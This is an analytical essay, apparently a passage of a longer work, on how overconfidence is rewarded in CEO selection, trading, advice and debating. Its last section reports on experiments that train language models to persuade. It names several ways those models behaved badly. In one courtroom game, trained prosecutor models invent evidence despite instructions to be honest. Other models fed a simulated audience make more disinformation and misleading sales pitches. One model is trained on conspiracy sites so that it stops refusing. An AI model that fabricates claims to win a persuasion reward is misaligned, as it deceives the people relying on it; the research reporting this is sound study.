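Goel and Thakor's model of a promotion contest predicts that overconfident managers will reach the top more often. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues tested this on 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011, mostly at companies in the S&P 1500 share index. The company promoted an insider in about 1,900 cases, with about four internal candidates on average. Banerjee and colleagues compared the candidates within each company, scoring confidence by dividing the gain per unexercised option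 by the share price, which gives 0.4 in the example above.

Candidates who scored one standard deviation higher on confidence had a nearly 30% chance of getting the job, up from 25%, after controlling for pay, shareholdings, age and current position. Companies with more confident executives were less likely to hire an outsider. The chance of promotion may fall at very high levels of confidence.

Comparing colleagues removes much of the influence of the share price, which is the same for everyone at the company. But the favourite for the job may still hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. Someone who expects to run the company soon may rightly be more hopeful about it, and selling just before the board decides could look disloyal. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that inside knowledge explains the measure, because Malmendier and Tate later found that chief executives classified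 as overconfident tended to lose money on their trades.

The link between confidence and promotion was significant only in larger companies. It was stronger in companies with low risk and little research spending, which suggests that some boards wanted a risk-taker to bring change. It was also stronger where directors sat on many other boards or were hard to remove. The published version of the research, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), emphasizes this last finding and suggests that such boards may mistake lucky risk-taking for skill.

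If boards often mistook luck for skill when choosing chief executives, their companies should do worse afterwards. The 2014 draft compared companies' market value, relative to the book value of their assets, two and three years after the appointment. On average, the new chief executive's confidence made no significant difference. More confident appointees were associated with higher value in large or low-risk companies, and with no significant drop in companies with busy or entrenched boards. The evidence that boards confuse luck with skill therefore comes from whom they chose, and there is no sign yet that shareholders lost money as a result.

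Li and Tong, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, asked whether boards choose differently after a bad experience. They studied 707 retirements and 356 firings of chief executives between 1992 and 2010. They classed executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options they could have exercised for a gain of at least 100% of the exercise price, as diffident if they exercised options for gains of 30% or less, and as rational otherwise. The table shows what happened when the departing chief executive was overconfident.

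| How the overconfident chief executive left | Overconfident share of senior managers | Overconfident share of promoted insiders | Overconfident share of hired outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 49.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Fired | 43.4% | 39.8% | 18.4% |

When a chief executive retired, an overconfident manager was about one and a half times as likely to get the job as a colleague who wasn't overconfident. When a chief executive was fired, this advantage disappeared, and boards that hired from outside the company mostly chose someone rational. Companies had invested well above the industry norm under the fired chief executives, and this excess shrank by more than half under their successors.

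Part of the pattern after retirements may come from a preference for successors who resemble the old boss. Diffident chief executives who retired also had a disproportionate number of diffident successors, though the difference was small. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Guenzel and Malmendier, 2020) reports an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. But resemblance can't explain the whole pattern, because across all retirements followed by an internal promotion, overconfident people made up a larger share of new chief executives than of senior managers. The shares were 37% and 25% in less innovative industries, and 44% and 34% in innovative ones.

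Li and Tong's main classification is also biased towards their result, because it counts what successors did after becoming chief executive, which gave them more years to qualify as overconfident than the colleagues they beat. Li and Tong report similar results using only behaviour before promotion. They also repeated the comparison without companies where all the managers fell into the same class, because a rising or falling share price could have caused that. Among successions that followed a retirement, 47% of managers were classed as overconfident, but the share among successors was still higher, at 59%.

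The published study, *Who shall succeed?* (Li and Tong, 2022), found that boards also leaned towards rational successors when the business was in recession or changing strategy. So boards seem able to recognise overconfidence, or something that goes with it, when they have a reason to look for it.

### Who gets fired

In *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011) argue, much as Goel and Thakor do, that moderately optimistic chief executives serve shareholders best. They found that chief executives with low or high optimism were more likely to be forced out than moderately optimistic ones. Li and Tong report that the sample covered 3,352 chief executives between 1992 and 2006, of whom 34% were highly optimistic and 9% had low optimism, and that the pattern held only in well-governed companies.

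Li and Tong's own data support the part of this finding about overconfident chief executives, who made up 41% of those fired and 35% of all chief executives. Diffident chief executives made up 7% of those fired and 5% of the total, a difference that could be due to chance.

If boards fire overconfident chief executives more often than others, longer tenure can't explain why so many are in office. Either overconfident people are more likely to reach the job, or people become overconfident on the way up or once they have it.

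### Did success come first?

Banerjee and colleagues measured confidence before promotion, so the top job can't have created the difference they found, but earlier successes could have. A manager whose first three projects went well may become too confident about the fourth, and those successes would also impress the board. Confidence and promotion would then be correlated even if the board ignored confidence.

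Guenzel and Malmendier give several reasons why experience may fail to correct executives' mistakes. Big decisions such as acquisitions are rare, and it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the person in charge. People also tend to take too much credit for their successes, like the traders in Gervais and Odean's model. They are more overconfident about outcomes they care about and think they control, which describes a chief executive's job well.

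To tell the two routes apart, a study would have to measure the same people before and after a partly lucky success, and compare them with equally able people who were unlucky. The promotion studies don't do this. Bayat and colleagues come closest, since they follow people from one company to another. They find that the same executive holds options at a company where business is good and sells them at one where it is bad, which fits the idea that success breeds overconfidence. But an executive with sound judgment would often do the same. The records therefore support the idea that promotion selects for overconfidence, but they don't show how the winners came to be overconfident.

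### Traders

Biais, Hilton and colleagues (2005) measured traders' self-assessment more directly in *Judgemental Overconfidence, Self-Monitoring, and Trading Performance in an Experimental Financial Market*. They tested how far 245 people overestimated the precision of their knowledge, then had them trade in a market where some participants had better information than others. Traders who overestimated their precision more made less money. They were prone to the winner's curse, in which someone who is too sure of an asset's value buys it from a person who knows it is worth less. The effect was strong among men and absent among women.

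Working traders show a similar pattern. In *Trading on Illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) gave 107 traders at investment banks in London a computer task in which they tried to raise an index by pressing keys that had no effect. Traders who thought they had a lot of control received lower ratings from their managers for analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. An illusion of control differs from poor calibration, but both involve overrating one's own powers.

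Barber and Odean studied private investors and inferred their confidence from how much they traded. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), they examined 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), they used sex as a stand-in for overconfidence, because earlier research had found men more overconfident about finance. Men traded 45% more than women. Trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. People may also trade a lot because they enjoy it, so trading volume is weaker evidence about their beliefs than a calibration test.

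These losses don't refute Hirshleifer and Luo's model, in which overconfident traders profit from other people's mispricing. In the market run by Biais and colleagues, by contrast, the person on the other side of a deal often knew more, and private investors paid a fee on every trade.

### Success that depends on an audience

The records of managers and traders provide little evidence about whether overconfidence helps people persuade. A trader's profit doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the trader convincing. Managers do have to convince a board, but the explanations above mostly concern the risks they took and their results.

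Sales staff would be a better test. Guenzel and Malmendier describe a study of 214 sales firms that promoted salespeople to manager largely for their current sales and gave less weight to the qualities that predict good management. Success at persuading customers therefore led to promotion, but this finding does not show whether the best sellers had an inflated view of themselves or their products.

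Job interviews also involve persuasion. Guenzel and Malmendier report that, among candidates the consulting firm assessed, those with higher general ability and better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired. The interpersonal skills included listening and openness to criticism, on which the nine Longholders scored low. This is weak evidence, given the small group, that the impression Longholders made in interviews did not help them reach the top.

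Overconfident managers don't always convince the people who fund them. Guenzel and Malmendier cite an analysis of 118 pharmaceutical research projects that used an economic model to estimate what managers and investors expected. The managers expected an average output worth $77.5 million a year, and the investors expected $12.5 million. The true average was $24.4 million.

The clearest case of an audience selecting overconfident people comes from political forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports on 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over many years he asked them for the probabilities of future events, such as whether a government would fall, and checked the outcomes. Experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock found that experts who explained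 everything through one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, but a single bold story is better television than a heavily qualified one.

The famous experts were overconfident even in the probabilities they gave to a researcher, so they were not merely acting certain for television viewers. Producers may have picked people who were already overconfident, or years of defending bold predictions in public may have made them so. Tetlock's comparison can't show which, because experts weren't randomly assigned to become famous.

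## Experiments on confidence and persuasion in people

Unlike Tetlock's comparison, experiments can test separately whether confidence persuades an audience and whether having an audience to persuade makes people more confident.

### Advisers, customers and teammates

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

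The students thought that the more confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed each adviser had made. It shouldn't affect that count, because if one adviser gives a stock a 60% chance of rising and another gives it 95%, both have predicted a rise and will be right or wrong together. Price and Stone explain the preference with a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

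Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied advisers trying to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a customer to themselves. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them make sales, but they exaggerated more when they had rivals.

*Convince with Confidence*, a post on the marketing blog Neuroscience Marketing, describes what may be the same research. Volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was. The blog reports that buyers gave more weight to confidence than to past accuracy. Advisers' stated confidence helped sell their advice, so the results concern expressed confidence, and the advisers may have known they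 were exaggerating.

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) studied private self-assessment and social standing in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. In one of six studies, MBA students marked which names and events they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Students who claimed to know more than they could have known later gained higher status in their project teams. In another study, overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent, such as speaking more, which may explain their higher status.

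The same researchers also found that people with a stronger desire for status tend to be more overconfident. Mayiwar and colleagues repeated that study in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) and got the same result. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the standardised association as 0.19 with the original measure of desire for status and 0.31 with a different one. Both associations are modest, and the replication did not test whether overconfidence gains people status.

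In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that a little thought will correct. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless an expert could reasonably be certain in that situation.

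Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions looked more expert if their confidence varied between predictions. Some advisers could improve their image by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. Listeners seem to take variation as a sign that an adviser can tell strong cases from weak ones, since an adviser with that ability would be surer of some predictions than others. But an adviser can vary the numbers without having that ability, and a listener who hasn't seen the outcomes can't tell whether the adviser has it.

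### What happens when listeners see the results

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses who got something wrong. Witnesses who had been confident about the error lost more credibility than those who had been unsure, and the less confident witness could even end up the more credible one. Suppose a witness says she is certain about the car but unsure about the time, and she turns out to be wrong about the time. Her doubt was justified, so people can still trust her about the car.

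Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) followed this up in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, which used two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People favoured the witness whose confidence matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested when this kind of correction happens. In their first study, confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but confident advisers who were inaccurate had little credibility. In the second, Sah and colleagues either withheld feedback on accuracy or charged for it, and participants relied on confidence instead. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded more confident.

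That last result complicates the earlier example of a persuasion reward with a penalty, which assumed a fixed chance $d$ that someone discovers a false claim. If customers check confident sellers less, $d$ falls as stated confidence rises. A boastful seller then risks a bigger penalty but is less likely to face it, so a penalty that would be large enough if $d$ were fixed may be too small.

Overconfident people don't always lose standing when others discover their true ability. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, ran three studies in which group members learned how good their colleagues really were at a task. The group members still viewed those who had overrated themselves positively.

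*Is overconfidence a social liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It compared people who expressed confidence in words with people who expressed it through their manner. Both kinds of overconfidence made a good first impression. Once the audience learned how people had performed, it rated those who had been overconfident in words below cautious people. Those who had only looked confident kept their advantage, because a confident manner by itself doesn't commit a person to a specific claim. They lost that advantage when their manner clearly referred to a specific claim that turned out to be false.

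Audiences are therefore most likely to punish overconfidence when they can learn the outcome at little cost and connect it to a specific claim the person made. This is hard for the router shop's customers. A customer whose new router doesn't help learns that "will" was wrong only after paying. The next customer learns of the failure only if someone publishes it. And if the seller wrote that the router was "a superb choice for a busy home", a failed video call wouldn't clearly contradict that.

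### Persuading others of one's own ability

Trivers's theory of self-deception predicts that people raise their private estimates of themselves when they expect to have to convince someone. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this in two experiments with 688 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The rest did not know about this. Before any interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two.

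The researchers used two possible bets to give participants an incentive to state their true confidence. For example, after a participant states a 70% chance of being in the top two, the computer draws a percentage at random. If it is above 70%, the participant gets a lottery with that chance of winning €3. If it is lower, the participant wins €3 only if they are in the top two. Someone who believes their chance is 50% but states 70% may therefore give up a 60% lottery for what they think is a 50% bet.

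Half of all participants are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. Estimates averaged 57.8% among people who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0% among those who expected to persuade an employer. Expecting to persuade an employer thus raised the average overestimate from about 8 percentage points to 12.

This result only just reached statistical significance, and it is not significant without one person in the comparison group who put the chance at an unusually low 5%. But the second experiment, with 400 people, found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

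The difficulty of the test may have affected how highly both groups rated themselves. Moore and Healy found that people tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. Difficulty can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because both took the same test.

Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether private confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball and the others had a 25% chance, so a black ball was evidence of being in the top two, but sometimes misleading. Luck alone could therefore give two equally able contestants different opinions of themselves before their interviews.

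In each interview, the contestant sat opposite an employer and said one sentence, giving the probability that they were in the top two. The employer, who earned money for accuracy, then made an estimate. Among contestants with the same actual performance, those who had seen a black ball got estimates 5.7 points higher. Each extra point of private confidence added about 0.32 points to the employer's estimate, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. Private confidence still raised estimates after the researchers controlled for the stated probability, so employers must have picked up something from the contestant's manner.

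If expecting to persuade someone adds 4 to 6 points to private confidence, and each point adds a third of a point to the employer's estimate, then together they raise the employer's estimate by one or two points. That could decide a close contest but would otherwise make little difference.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute course in spotting lies. In those sessions, contestants' private confidence gave them no measurable advantage. But very few of these contestants happened to see a misleading ball, which made it nearly impossible to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

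### Choosing what to look at

People may also persuade themselves by controlling what they see. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to write about a man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and others had to describe their own impression of him. They learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any time. Some saw Mark behave well at first and badly later, and others saw the reverse.

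People assigned to praise Mark stopped watching videos about him sooner if the flattering ones came first. They also ended up with a better opinion of him and wrote essays that readers found more convincing. People assigned to criticise him showed a similar pattern. The writers stopped collecting evidence once they had what they needed, so they could have formed their opinions without misreading anything they saw.

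It is less clear that believing in Mark made the essays better. A writer who has seen only Mark's good deeds will write a more one-sided essay, which readers might find convincing whatever the writer believes.

Commissions can have a similar effect on sellers. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reviews laboratory studies of people who have to argue for something. In one of them, by Chen and Gesche, advisers who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely than other advisers to choose it for themselves. That experiment had only 99 participants, but Schwardmann and colleagues note that financial advisers outside the laboratory also put their own money into the underperforming funds that pay them sales commissions, and suggest that self-persuasion may be the reason.

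### Debaters who have to argue for a side

Participants in laboratory experiments are usually new to the task and have little at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore studied debaters at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries, had more than two years' experience on average, and filled in 4,854 surveys about 19 motions.

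Competitive debating is well suited to this question because the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters learn the motion and their side, prepare for 15 minutes without doing any research, and then debate for an hour. They know that being assigned a side is not evidence that it is right, so any difference between the two sides' beliefs must come from having to argue.

The researchers surveyed the debaters just before they spoke and again afterwards, before the judges announced the result. One motion was "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. They also estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates taking place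 in other rooms, and they divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned on the issue.

The debaters earned lottery tickets for accuracy under a version of the Brier score, which set their chance of winning the prize at 1 minus the squared error of their report.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, proposers and opponents had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought factual claims that suited their side were more likely to be true, and the two groups' estimates differed by 7.2 percentage points. Their confidence that the proposing side would win in other debates differed by 5.9 points, while their donations hardly differed.

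These gaps compare two groups whose beliefs moved in opposite directions. If both moved equally far, the average debater's beliefs shifted by about half the gap, or three to four points. Judges at the online competitions answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend. Their average fell between the two groups' averages, as expected if both groups had moved.

An hour of hearing the other side's arguments didn't clearly reduce the difference between the two sides. After the debate, the factual gap was 5.1 points and the confidence gap, measured at that stage only in the online tournaments, was 7.9 points. A small but significant gap in donations had also appeared. The debaters had listened, since they could name more arguments for the opposing side than before. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate factual effect remained. Schwardmann and colleagues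 could not contact the debaters later, so it is not known whether the effect lasted a week.

### How firm is the effect?

In the online competitions, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize made no clear difference, but the test was too imprecise to rule one out. For factual beliefs, the results are consistent with anything from the larger prize removing most of the effect to nearly doubling it. The confidence gap was 9.0 points with the small prize and about 5.0 with the large one, but this drop could be due to chance.

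Even €50 was a weak incentive to correct an error of this size. Under the Brier score, a debater who reports 3.6 points more than they believe lowers their chance of winning by 0.13 percentage points, which is worth about six cents when the prize is €50. Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost of self-persuasion much higher, at about €2, because debaters won less often than judges who answered the same questions. But some of that difference may come from the judges' knowledge. The payments would have discouraged debaters from reporting wildly inflated numbers, but not from slightly favouring their side.

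Debaters had little reason to slant their survey answers deliberately, though. The surveys didn't affect the debate, and only 19% of debaters guessed anything close to the purpose of the research. Excluding those debaters did not shrink the effect.

Among debaters with above-average experience, the factual gap was less than half as large as among the others, but their confidence in their side's chances was just as biased. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. Judges, who are usually experienced debaters, overestimated the factual gap at the online competitions, predicting 10.5 points when the actual gap was 7.8.

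The effect also varied widely by topic. The factual gap was more than three times the average on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, and close to zero on some other motions. An experiment that uses a single topic could therefore find a large effect or none.

The effect on debaters, averaged over the three measures, was about a fifth of the average effect in seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compared. The laboratory effects may be larger because researchers chose especially divisive topics or because journals preferred large results. Another team exactly repeated one of the seven studies, on bargaining over a fictitious lawsuit, and found effects about half the original size.

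### Believing the case and believing in oneself

A debater may come to think that a motion is right without thinking any better of their own skill. Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters about debates in other rooms so that the answers would reflect the strength of the case, not the debater's skill in arguing it. They did not ask the debaters how likely they were to win their own debate.

Debaters can become less certain as they move towards their own side. A debater who raises the probability of a claim that helps their side from 30% to 34% has become less sure that it is false, and if the claim is true, their forecast has improved. Random assignment shows that having to argue a side distorts beliefs, but whether a given debater ends up overconfident depends on what they believed at the start and whether the claim is true.

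Evidence that persuasion makes people overrate themselves therefore has to come from studies of how they rate their own performance. Schwardmann and colleagues report experiments with face-to-face interviews and one by Solda and colleagues, in which 600 online workers had to convince others in writing that they had done well on a test. The table shows both alongside the debating results. Its last column divides each difference by the spread of answers, so that results on different scales can be compared.

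| What people had to argue | Belief measured | People | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I did well on the test", face to face | Own chance of being in the top two of four | 688 | 6 points, against people with nobody to persuade | 0.31 |
| "I did well on the test", in writing | Own number of correct answers, from 0 to 31 | 600 | 0.65 answers, against people with nobody to persuade | 0.11 |
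| One side of a motion | Chance that convenient facts are true | 473 | 7.2 points between the two sides | 0.26 |
| One side of a motion | Chance that the proposing side wins elsewhere | 473 | 5.9 points between the two sides | 0.23 |

Having to persuade someone seems to raise people's opinion of their own performance slightly. The effect was smaller among people who wrote to their audience than among those who met them. That fits Trivers's theory, since a liar gives away less in writing. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, tests and payments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

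A less strategic explanation is that people believe their own side because they have spent time thinking of arguments for it. Before the debates, debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. They also found weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored slightly higher with the judges.

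Self-deception, as Trivers describes it, depends on the risk that a speaker will reveal a lie. The imbalance in arguments could affect any reasoner that collects points for one side and then fails to allow for how it collected them. It doesn't require that risk or a self-image to protect.

In the face-to-face and debating experiments, people's beliefs had already shifted before the contestants met an employer or the debaters spoke. Preparing or expecting to persuade was enough to shift them, without any reward for succeeding. The closest counterpart is therefore a model that has just been instructed to argue for one side, before any reinforcement learning.

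## Experiments that train models to persuade and sell

A language model trained to persuade is rewarded for it over thousands of attempts, whereas the debaters had no such reward while they prepared. Several teams have trained models this way and compared them before and after. They mostly measured how persuasive the model became and how many false statements it wrote. Neither measure shows how confident the model is that it is right.

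### Training that raises persuasion, and training that doesn't

Wei and colleagues built their courtroom game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. They trained on 1,121 and kept 100 for testing. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor sees. The prosecutors were two small open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model whose weights stayed fixed. A neutral juror started at a 50% probability of guilt. A stubborn juror started at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

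The stubborn juror started at a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised this to 59% on average, and the larger one to 47%. After 100 training steps, both raised it to about 96%. Some test cases had stronger evidence than others, but an average that high leaves little room for the juror's estimates to differ between them.

Other teams have used reinforcement learning with a model as the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for moving a listener along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated listener after each turn, such as whether it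 was now more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader when "yes" became more probable. None of the questions was about whether the persuader's claims were true. Their model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained only on the outcome.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simpler method to train models to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of twenty people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages. El and Zou trained one Qwen model and one Llama model,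 each with about 8 billion parameters, in both ways. Against their untrained versions, the trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of the audience's choices, where 50% would be a tie.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report testing persuasion on 76,977 people in Britain. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The version published in *Science* has the same headline figures.

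Researchers tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. They fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment, and they separately tested best-of-n selection. For selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. Selection made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

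Selection had a smaller effect on commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. Similarly, a promotion contest gives risk-takers little advantage if everyone's results are nearly alike.

Fine-tuning did work in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. The model first imitated conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive. It then imitated persuasive arguments. Finally, through preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of arguments to favour the one that had persuaded readers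 more.

Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments raised the average change in readers' attitudes from 0.10 to 0.18 on the scale used by Dalmiere and colleagues. After preference optimisation, the average was 0.19, which is 0.03 standard deviations higher. The team cautions that this doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive. With about 175 readers for each model, the data are consistent with preference optimisation having any effect from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of the same size.

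The pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had already been trained to imitate, so there may have been little left to learn. The training also included no reactions to the model's own writing. By contrast, Wei and colleagues, El and Zou, and Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a reward model, all scored the model's own attempts. So a model can go through training designed to make it persuasive without becoming noticeably more persuasive. If its self-assessment also stayed the same, that would be little evidence about the effects of a successful persuasion reward.

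### False claims

Against the stubborn juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after it, although they were instructed to be honest about what they presented. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the case came from an Old Bailey trial held before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist.

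Such inventions worked because Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might leave things out but that any evidence presented was true. A stubborn juror who wants specific proof and believes all of it is easiest to convince with invented proof. By the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one invention, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one.

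The habit of making things up carried over to tasks outside the training data, including persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice to a patient. The larger prosecutor model's invented claims more than doubled in these conversations too.

The same Qwen model that played the juror also worked as the auditor that counted inventions. It had the full list of evidence only as auditor, so the count is less circular than it might seem. Doctoral students checked its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but they were reviewing verdicts the auditor had already given, which makes agreement easier. The 30 games also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, leaving out the models trained on persuasion alone, whose inventions had increased the most.

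El and Zou report percentage increases from low starting rates, which makes their headline figures look even more dramatic, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product or as disinformation. The figures in brackets are the share of the audience's choices that the trained model won.

| Task and model | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning (choices won) | After text feedback (choices won) |
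|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (50.1%) | 1.27% (50.5%) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (56.3%) | 2.60% (55.9%) |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (52.4%) | 7.23% (53.0%) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (54.2%) | 6.41% (54.9%) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (55.4%) | 4.79% (57.5%) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (52.8%) | 5.53% (52.4%) |

The 188.6% rise on social media is from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts tested. Only the social media figures in the abstract come from a single model trained in a single way. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading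 pitches per thousand. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across the two models and five kinds of misconduct, misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell while the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better. A person who checked 20 sales pitches agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, but the measured rates are so low that even rare errors matter. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone would produce a rate above Qwen's starting rate.

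In the experiments on people, selecting the most persuasive reply lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues raised it by 4.89 points. The increase may be due to who wrote the dialogues, which came from a collection that included tens of thousands of conversations with GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the smaller Llama. Another model rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

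Best-of-n selection doesn't change a model's weights, so the selected messages became less accurate while the model's self-assessment stayed the same. Pressure to persuade can therefore make a text less accurate without changing the model's reported beliefs, so a rise in false claims is not evidence of self-persuasion.

A model's text can become more overconfident without more emphatic wording if its claims become less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If the model stated every claim as plain fact and readers took each one as certain, the gap between implied confidence and accuracy would grow from 22 to 38 percentage points.

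### Do the false claims persuade?

Rewarding a model for persuasion will directly reinforce false claims if those claims win people over. If they only accompany something else that persuades, developers could remove them without making the model much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a byproduct of persuasion rather than a cause of it. The amount of information in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to make so many claims may run out of facts it knows well. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is between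 six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, false claims gave no extra persuasive benefit. They also told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use information, and it did not become more persuasive. But that increase is too small to rule out a modest advantage from lying.

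The courtroom results are evidence for the opposite. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts and sorted the prosecutors' methods into 42 strategies, 11 of which they considered misaligned. After removing average differences between cases, models and instructions, they found that inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly linked to conviction. Logical argument was also linked to conviction, so honest methods were available, but the reward did not distinguish them from the others.

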